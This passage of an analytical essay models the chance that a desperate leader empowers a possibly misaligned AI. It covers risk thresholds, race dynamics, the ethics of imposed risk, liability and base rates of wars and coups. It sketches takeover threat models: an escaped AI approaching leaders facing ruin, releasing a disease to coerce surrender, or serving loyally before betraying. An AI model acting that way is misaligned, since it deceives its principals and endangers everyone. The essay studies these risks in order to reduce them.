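| 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1% |
| Everyone else | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 8,000 |

If betrayal would kill everyone, a leader facing ruin should accept a huge range of gambles that everyone else should want to stop. A secure leader with the same AI would refuse once the chance of betrayal passed 2.5 percent. Even the secure leader's self-interest is a poor safeguard for humanity, because that limit still allows 200 million deaths on average, compared with 7.2 billion at the doomed leader's limit.

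The last column shows that the gamble could also be good for the world. If a betrayal would kill at most a million people, an impartial observer who was sure the massacre was coming should want her to take the gamble. But it would be hard to know in advance that the deaths would stop there. If a betrayal had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the acceptable chance of betrayal would fall from 90 percent to about 11 percent.

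### Who gains and who only bears the risk

The president's citizens share her interest in a rescue only if the enemy plans to kill them too. Otherwise, gambling on the AI mostly adds to their danger.

The enemy's people would suffer from a successful rescue as well as from a betrayal, because the AI would win the war by killing their soldiers. Any estimate of *H* should subtract those deaths and any harm the president would do after winning. If she would go on to murder a million people, even a perfectly loyal AI would leave the world worse off by helping her win.

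People in neutral countries and future generations would share the danger for almost no gain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that future generations cannot penalise a company for harming them or prevent the harm. An AI that kept control for centuries could harm each generation in turn. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction also wrongs the people who would otherwise have been born. Counting another 80 billion of them would make the limits in the bottom row about 11 times stricter.

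### When a rival would take the same risk

The president might reply that refusing would protect nobody, because her enemy is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses such a race. Suppose that whoever deploys first has a 30 percent chance of destroying both sides and otherwise wins everything. If one side waits, its rival deploys and the chance of destruction is still 30 percent. Each side therefore compares only winning with losing, and the size of the disaster does not affect its choice.

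Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both sides race to deploy even though deploying has negative expected value. The region grows as the possible disaster gets worse, because more deployments have negative expected value while the pressure to deploy stays the same. Each racer also ignores the harm to the other, so in a two-player race the total harm is twice what either of them counts. The model leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would be far larger.

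Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the prospect of a severe enough disaster can make both sides hold back. They study the choice before a race has started, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. The president's excuse depends on a similar assumption, because if her enemy is winning with ordinary weapons, refusing to use the AI removes the danger it poses. If both sides put an untrusted AI in command, each with an independent 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 51 percent.

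### Whether it can be right to impose the risk

Judged by its combined effect on everyone, a gamble is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its harms on average. But most people would also want to know who bears the risk and whether those people agreed to it.

A rule that nobody may expose another person to any risk without consent would forbid driving through a town where other people live, as Sven Ove Hansson observes in his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This difficulty is usually called the problem of paralysis, as in the title of Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. Allowing risks below some threshold might help, but Nozick doubted that this would suit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

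Judging risks only by average harm avoids paralysis but rules out special caution about large disasters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty. The second causes half as many deaths on average, so anyone who holds this view and values lives equally must choose it. Someone who preferred the first would probably want even stricter limits than those in the table.

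Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The theory compares people's complaints one at a time, without adding them up. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far stronger than any other single person's, so killing him is wrong.

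Contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. Those who take the *ex ante* view discount each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of saving the president and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Forbidding the gamble would deprive her of a 10 percent chance of survival, while allowing it would expose each stranger to only a 1 percent chance of death. Her complaint is the strongest, so the simplest version of the theory permits the gamble, even though it would kill 80 million people on average.

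A contractualist could answer that contractualism is a test of general principles rather than single acts. If 20 desperate leaders took the same gamble during a stranger's lifetime, his total risk would be about 18 percent, and he could reasonably object to a principle that allowed such gambles. This answer is weaker if such leaders are very rare.

The *ex post* view gives full weight to any harm that someone will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody knows who. Endörfer describes ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury from falling debris. About ten of them will probably be hurt, and on the strictest version of this view, their complaints would be enough to ban air travel.

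The *ex post* view may not forbid the president's gamble, because Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. The gamble has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 99 percent chance of killing nobody, so it fails that test. He allows that *ex post* contractualists might discount complaints in such cases. That would make the theory stricter about aircraft debris than about human extinction, so it seems to need some repair.

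Air travel is easier to defend because airlines can compensate the people they injure. The president could not compensate anyone if the AI betrayed her and killed everyone. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could not realistically repair. Her gamble would be wrong by that standard even if betrayal were unlikely.

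Hansson suggests thinking about risk as a fair exchange, in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive. A farmer in a neutral country gains nothing from the president's bargain, and he will almost certainly never need to make one himself. He might gain from an arrangement in which countries shelter defeated leaders who refuse to empower an untrusted AI, even if this means living near a former dictator.

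### The fear that a bomb would burn the atmosphere

A few people have judged a possible risk to everyone before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had checked the idea and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and two colleagues later calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. But they thought more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

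Probably no one used the threshold of three in a million that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, it comes from a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with him. Horgan reports Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the two figures imply about 7,000 and 800 deaths on average, respectively.

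Bethe rejected both the number and the idea of assigning a probability. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. But Compton does seem to have worried about the danger. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

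Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Compton said this, he was prepared to accept his country's defeat to protect everyone else, though he was not facing execution himself. Albert Speer's memoir describes a more selfish kind of caution. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" in 1942 to hear that a bomb might turn "the earth under his rule" into a glowing star. Hitler still had an empire to lose then, but he had lost it by the time he gave his scorched-earth order in March 1945.

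The physicists could check one another's calculations and test whether the danger disappeared even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for an AI's loyalty. The president would also have only three weeks, and her own life would depend on the answer.

### Making developers pay for uninsurable risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers bear more of the risk they create. The main obstacle is that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. In a post for the research institute LawAI, Weil calls these risks uninsurable.

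Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks through punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. For the developer to face that cost in advance, a court would have to add $100 billion in damages if the smaller accident happened.

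The threat of liability would be weaker because of the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Liability would cost a company worth $5 billion about $50 million on average, a twentieth of the $1 billion it should take into account.

Insurance could cover part of the gap, up to the limit of the policy. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version of Weil's plan in which developers must buy more coverage as their models become more dangerous. They would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to the rule for people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

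The plan also needs smaller accidents to happen first. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might prevent these accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked when setting damages. Other legal scholars think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because liability directly addresses the harm that developers impose on others.

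Tan argues that liability can discourage even a deployment that might end the world. A developer can't know beforehand whether a misaligned AI would cause extinction or a smaller disaster after which courts could still punish the developer, so it has to take the possibility of punishment seriously. This gives the developer a reason to be careful only if it expects to have assets left for a court to take.

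The president expects to have nothing left, but the company that supplies her AI may be rich and have most of its property in a peaceful country. If the company had to pay for what the AI did under her command, it would have a strong reason to refuse her, however desperate she was.

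## How likely it is that someone facing ruin takes the gamble

A company that refuses to supply the president removes only one danger, because other people may be just as desperate in the same year. Each may be very unlikely to empower a misaligned AI, but the chance that at least one does can still be high.

Let *q* now be the chance that one person in serious danger does this in a given year, and let *n* be the number of such people. Each of them refrains with probability 1 − *q*. If their choices are independent, meaning that one person's choice tells us nothing about another's, they all refrain with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

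1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a longer period, we multiply *n* by the number of years. The table assumes 20 people a year.

| *q* | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Years until the chance reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 35 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 347 |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows *q*. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same formula to estimate how long civilisation would last if each of many people had a small yearly chance of ending it.

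The formula also works when leaders differ in how likely they are to take the gamble. Suppose 19 leaders each have a 0.1 percent chance of taking it in a given year and one has a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them takes it that year is then about 12 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the one leader, who adds as much as about 105 of the others would. Other governments might therefore achieve more by finding that leader and offering her a way out than by making all 20 slightly more careful.

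### How many people are in serious danger

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 armed conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Only 13 of the 65 were wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths that year.

The total number of conflicts depends heavily on how "conflict" is defined. HIIK's *359 Conflicts Globally* (2026), from a research institute in Heidelberg, includes nonviolent disputes. Only 12 of the 47 conflicts it lists in Europe were violent.

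The 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*, and only 16 of those countries had just one. Myanmar had five civil conflicts, while Israel had two civil conflicts and three international ones. A government involved in five conflicts still has only one leader, so counting a president for each conflict would count some of them more than once. Each civil conflict also has at least one rebel commander, who may also expect to die if he loses. Counting one commander for each of the 57 civil conflicts and one head of government for each of the 35 countries would give 92 leaders.

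Most of these leaders are not facing ruin, because they are winning or the fighting is small and far from the capital. Rustad also reports 75 conflicts in which no state took part, many of them between criminal gangs. A gang leader may well expect a violent death, but he has much less power to hand over than a head of state.

Coups put more people in danger. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The successful and failed coups together average about 11 a year. A successful coup endangers the old leader and a failed one endangers the plotters, so each puts at least one person in a position that might resemble the president's.

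Political scientists count coups differently too. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a separate dataset that covers only open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of government. Index on Censorship reports that Powell and Thyne found 13 attempts in Africa between 2021 and 2023, eight of which succeeded.

Adding leaders who lost power irregularly as a third group would be a mistake. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, reports 374 such exits between 1945 and 2015, about five a year, but 246 were coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports only about 145 from the same dataset and years. Zhu's figure fits better with the roughly 500 irregular and foreign removals that Goemans and his co-authors recorded after 1918.

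The ruler of Niger could enter the count several times. Attackers struck the airport in his capital three times in the first eight months of 2026. Two rival jihadist groups carried out the first two attacks, and his own soldiers carried out the third, according to the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026). Powell and Thyne provisionally recorded the third attack as a coup attempt, so he could appear both as a party to two conflicts and as the target of a coup attempt.

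Nobody seems to publish a count of failing AI developers. Inflection AI, Stability AI and Builder.ai ran into difficulty within about two years of each other, which suggests that at least one or two developers do so each year. However, the founders of these three companies did not face prison or death for running out of money.

If each of the 13 wars has one losing leader and each of the 11 coups endangers one person, the total is 24. Stalemates and double counting would lower that total, while AI companies and wars with several losers would raise it. So twenty a year is a reasonable round estimate of how many people are in serious danger, but it is far too high for how many are certain to face ruin.

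### The steps between danger and the gamble

One of these 20 people empowers a misaligned AI only if five things happen: she faces ruin, she has access to a sufficiently capable AI, the AI is misaligned and willing to help, she accepts its help, and nobody can stop her. Multiplying the five probabilities gives *q*.

We have fairly good data only for the first step. About 38 percent of leaders who lost power irregularly went to prison or died within a year, and the rough estimates for leaders who lost wars were mostly lower, so 25 percent is a plausible starting value. The 20 percent for access is an assumed input, not a forecast.

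The chance that the AI is misaligned and willing is a guess. Surveys of researchers cover a different question, how AI will turn out for the world as a whole. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. The paper's own estimate of the risk is 15 percent. A disaster could happen even if most AI systems were loyal, and many systems could be misaligned without causing one, so this estimate is weak evidence about the particular AI the president might use.

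We can also only guess whether she would accept. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies smaller wars, assumes that leaders consider losing worse than the danger of misalignment, but acknowledges that they might prefer to wait for a reliable system because a serious error could lose them the war or their position. It also leaves open whether such wars create more pressure to deploy AI than ordinary competition will.

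Coups are a rough comparison for the last step, since plotters also need several people to cooperate and keep a secret. About 54 percent of the coup attempts in the Cline Center's data succeeded, or 41 percent if we include conspiracies. The true share is probably lower, because the data leave out plots that collapsed unnoticed. But the president already commands the army, which could make her plan easier to carry out than a coup.

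With the starting values in the table, *q* is 0.1 percent and the chance over ten years is 18 percent. The last two columns change one step at a time.

| Step | Basis | Starting value | Ten-year chance with a lower value | Ten-year chance with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces ruin | Data on leaders' fates | 25% | 4% (if 5%) | 33% (if 50%) |
| Has access to a capable AI | Input | 20% | 2% (if 2%) | 63% (if 100%) |
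| AI is misaligned and willing | Guess | 20% | 2% (if 2%) | 45% (if 60%) |
| Accepts | Guess | 20% | 2% (if 2%) | 55% (if 80%) |
| Nobody stops it | Comparison with coups | 50% | 4% (if 10%) | 30% (if 90%) |

The chance over ten years is about one in 125,000 if all five lower values are right, while the gamble is almost certain within a year if all five higher values are right. I don't think anyone could defend a precise estimate on this evidence. Better data on wars and coups would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other steps.

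Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If 5 percent of all leaders in danger would accept an untrusted AI, but 20 percent of those facing ruin would, the right figure for the fourth step is 20 percent. Using 5 percent would make *q* four times too small.

A very low estimate of *q* deserves particular suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose an analyst puts *q* at one in a million, which gives a 0.02 percent chance over ten years. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and *q* is really 1 percent, the ten-year chance rises to about 0.9 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

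### When leaders' choices depend on the same things

The formula treats leaders' decisions as independent, but they may all be considering copies of the same AI. If it is loyal, none of them can empower a misaligned AI by enlisting it, and if it is misaligned, all of them might. They would also read the same warnings from scientists and learn from the same disasters.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leading AI is misaligned. Each of the 20 leaders has a 10 percent chance of empowering it in a given year if it is misaligned, and no chance if it isn't. Each leader's *q* is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of them empowers it is much lower than before.

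| How the choices are connected | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 87% |
| Same AI for ten years, leaders otherwise independent | 9% | 10% |
| All accept or all refuse, with a new decision each year | 1% | 10% |
| All accept or all refuse, with one decision for the decade | 1% | 1% |

When all the leaders make the same choice, the yearly chance that anyone gambles is *q*, however many leaders there are. But the average number of gambles is one every five years in every row. Correlation makes it more likely both that nobody gambles and that many leaders gamble at once. Several simultaneous betrayals could be much harder to contain than one.

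The first gamble would also affect later ones. If an AI visibly betrayed a government, other leaders might refuse similar offers. If it rescued one, they might become more willing. A rise in *q* from 1 to 5 percent would raise the yearly chance from 18 to 64 percent. A misaligned AI might serve its first user well for years before betraying her, so other leaders could see the success long before the betrayal.

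A rescue could create another desperate leader. If the AI saved the president by destroying her enemy's army, the enemy's leader would then face ruin. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) simulated how one global crisis can set off others. Even a cascade started by a water shortage, the least contagious risk shown, had more than a 1 percent chance of lasting over eight centuries. The study is not about AI, and such long cascades depend heavily on its assumptions, but it suggests that treating crises as separate can seriously understate how long the danger lasts.

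### When the most optimistic leader decides

Even leaders who cared only about the common good could produce a bad result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who could each take some step alone, such as a country that could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each judges the step's value with some random error and acts if it seems good for everyone. If the step is actually harmful, one actor's mistake is enough to cause the harm.

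If each person wrongly approves of the step with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In one of their examples, the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent.

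Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the leader who enlists an AI is likely to be one who overestimated its loyalty. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of being loyal and 20 leaders' estimates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, the most optimistic leader will put the chance at about 78 percent.

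One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases involves fear of losing a war. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

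Tan finds a related effect in races to deploy AI. If each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, then the worse the disaster it fears, the more reason it has to deploy first. Tan concludes that the people most worried about a catastrophe may race the fastest.

Someone who understands the curse can correct for it by asking what she should believe if she is the only one who wants to go ahead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the evidence looks favourable, but if four people could each act, each should wait until the action looks better than zero by a full standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that rational people would make this correction, so acting alone need not lead to the curse. They could also share their evidence or hold a vote, but a president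 with three weeks left may not know who else is considering the gamble, and she might not want to tell them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not show unilateral action to be harmful overall. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record is unclear, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Their argument against acting unilaterally is stronger for irreversible steps, so even a good case for tolerating leaks does little to justify letting one leader empower an untrusted AI.

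The curse matters more for leaders who have something to lose, or who care enough about strangers to refuse the gamble if they understood the danger. A leader so desperate that she should accept any odds would gamble even if she estimated the AI's loyalty correctly, so the curse makes less difference to her decision.

Needing everyone's cooperation can make a plan safer, because the most reluctant person decides whether it happens. If a president needs five officials to connect the AI, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33 percent. She could improve her chances by replacing those who refuse, if she has time.

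### An AI that can choose whom to ask

The calculation so far assumes that leaders look for an AI. But a misaligned AI that could contact leaders, like the escaped systems in Shulman's scenario, could look for those who already face ruin, and it might need only one of them to accept.

In such a case, the AI provides the access and is already willing, so only the last two steps remain. With the starting values, each offer has a 10 percent chance of success, which is 100 times the original *q*. Ten independent offers would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one bargain. This must still be multiplied by the chance that such an AI exists and is free to make offers, but only once rather than separately for each leader. If that chance is 5 percent, the overall chance of at least one bargain is about 3 percent.

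An AI could also make more people desperate. In the interview with Patel, Shulman describes an AI that releases a deadly disease after developing the countermeasures. People who surrendered to the AI would live, and everyone else would visibly be dying. Many governments would then face ruin at the same time.

However, any leader who refuses the AI's offer could expose it. Suppose each offer has a 10 percent chance of success, and each failed offer has a 30 percent chance of getting the AI discovered and shut down. The AI then has at most about a 27 percent chance of ever succeeding, no matter how many leaders it can approach. If the chance of discovery is 60 percent instead, the chance of success falls to about 16 percent. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by rewarding leaders who report such offers, perhaps with asylum, and by promising not to punish them for having listened.

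### When enlisting an AI does not lead to catastrophe

All these figures concern the chance that someone empowers a misaligned AI, but most such attempts might not cause a global catastrophe. The capital could fall before the AI controlled much, or the enemy could destroy the AI's computers. A betrayal might also stay within one country, as most coups do. If 5 percent of these attempts led to a global catastrophe, the chance of one within ten years would be about 1 percent when *q* is 0.1 percent, and between 9 and 10 percent when *q* is 1 percent.

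That 5 percent is another guess, and it would probably change as AI improved. A weak system might do little more than lose the president's drones, while a much stronger one might spread beyond her country before anyone could stop it. So even many contained failures with weak systems would be poor evidence that the next attempt would stay contained.

Failures could still be useful if people found out about them. A government that survived a betrayal by an AI would have records of what the AI promised and how it behaved beforehand. Even if the next president facing ruin still wanted to take the gamble, publishing those records could persuade her engineers to refuse to help.
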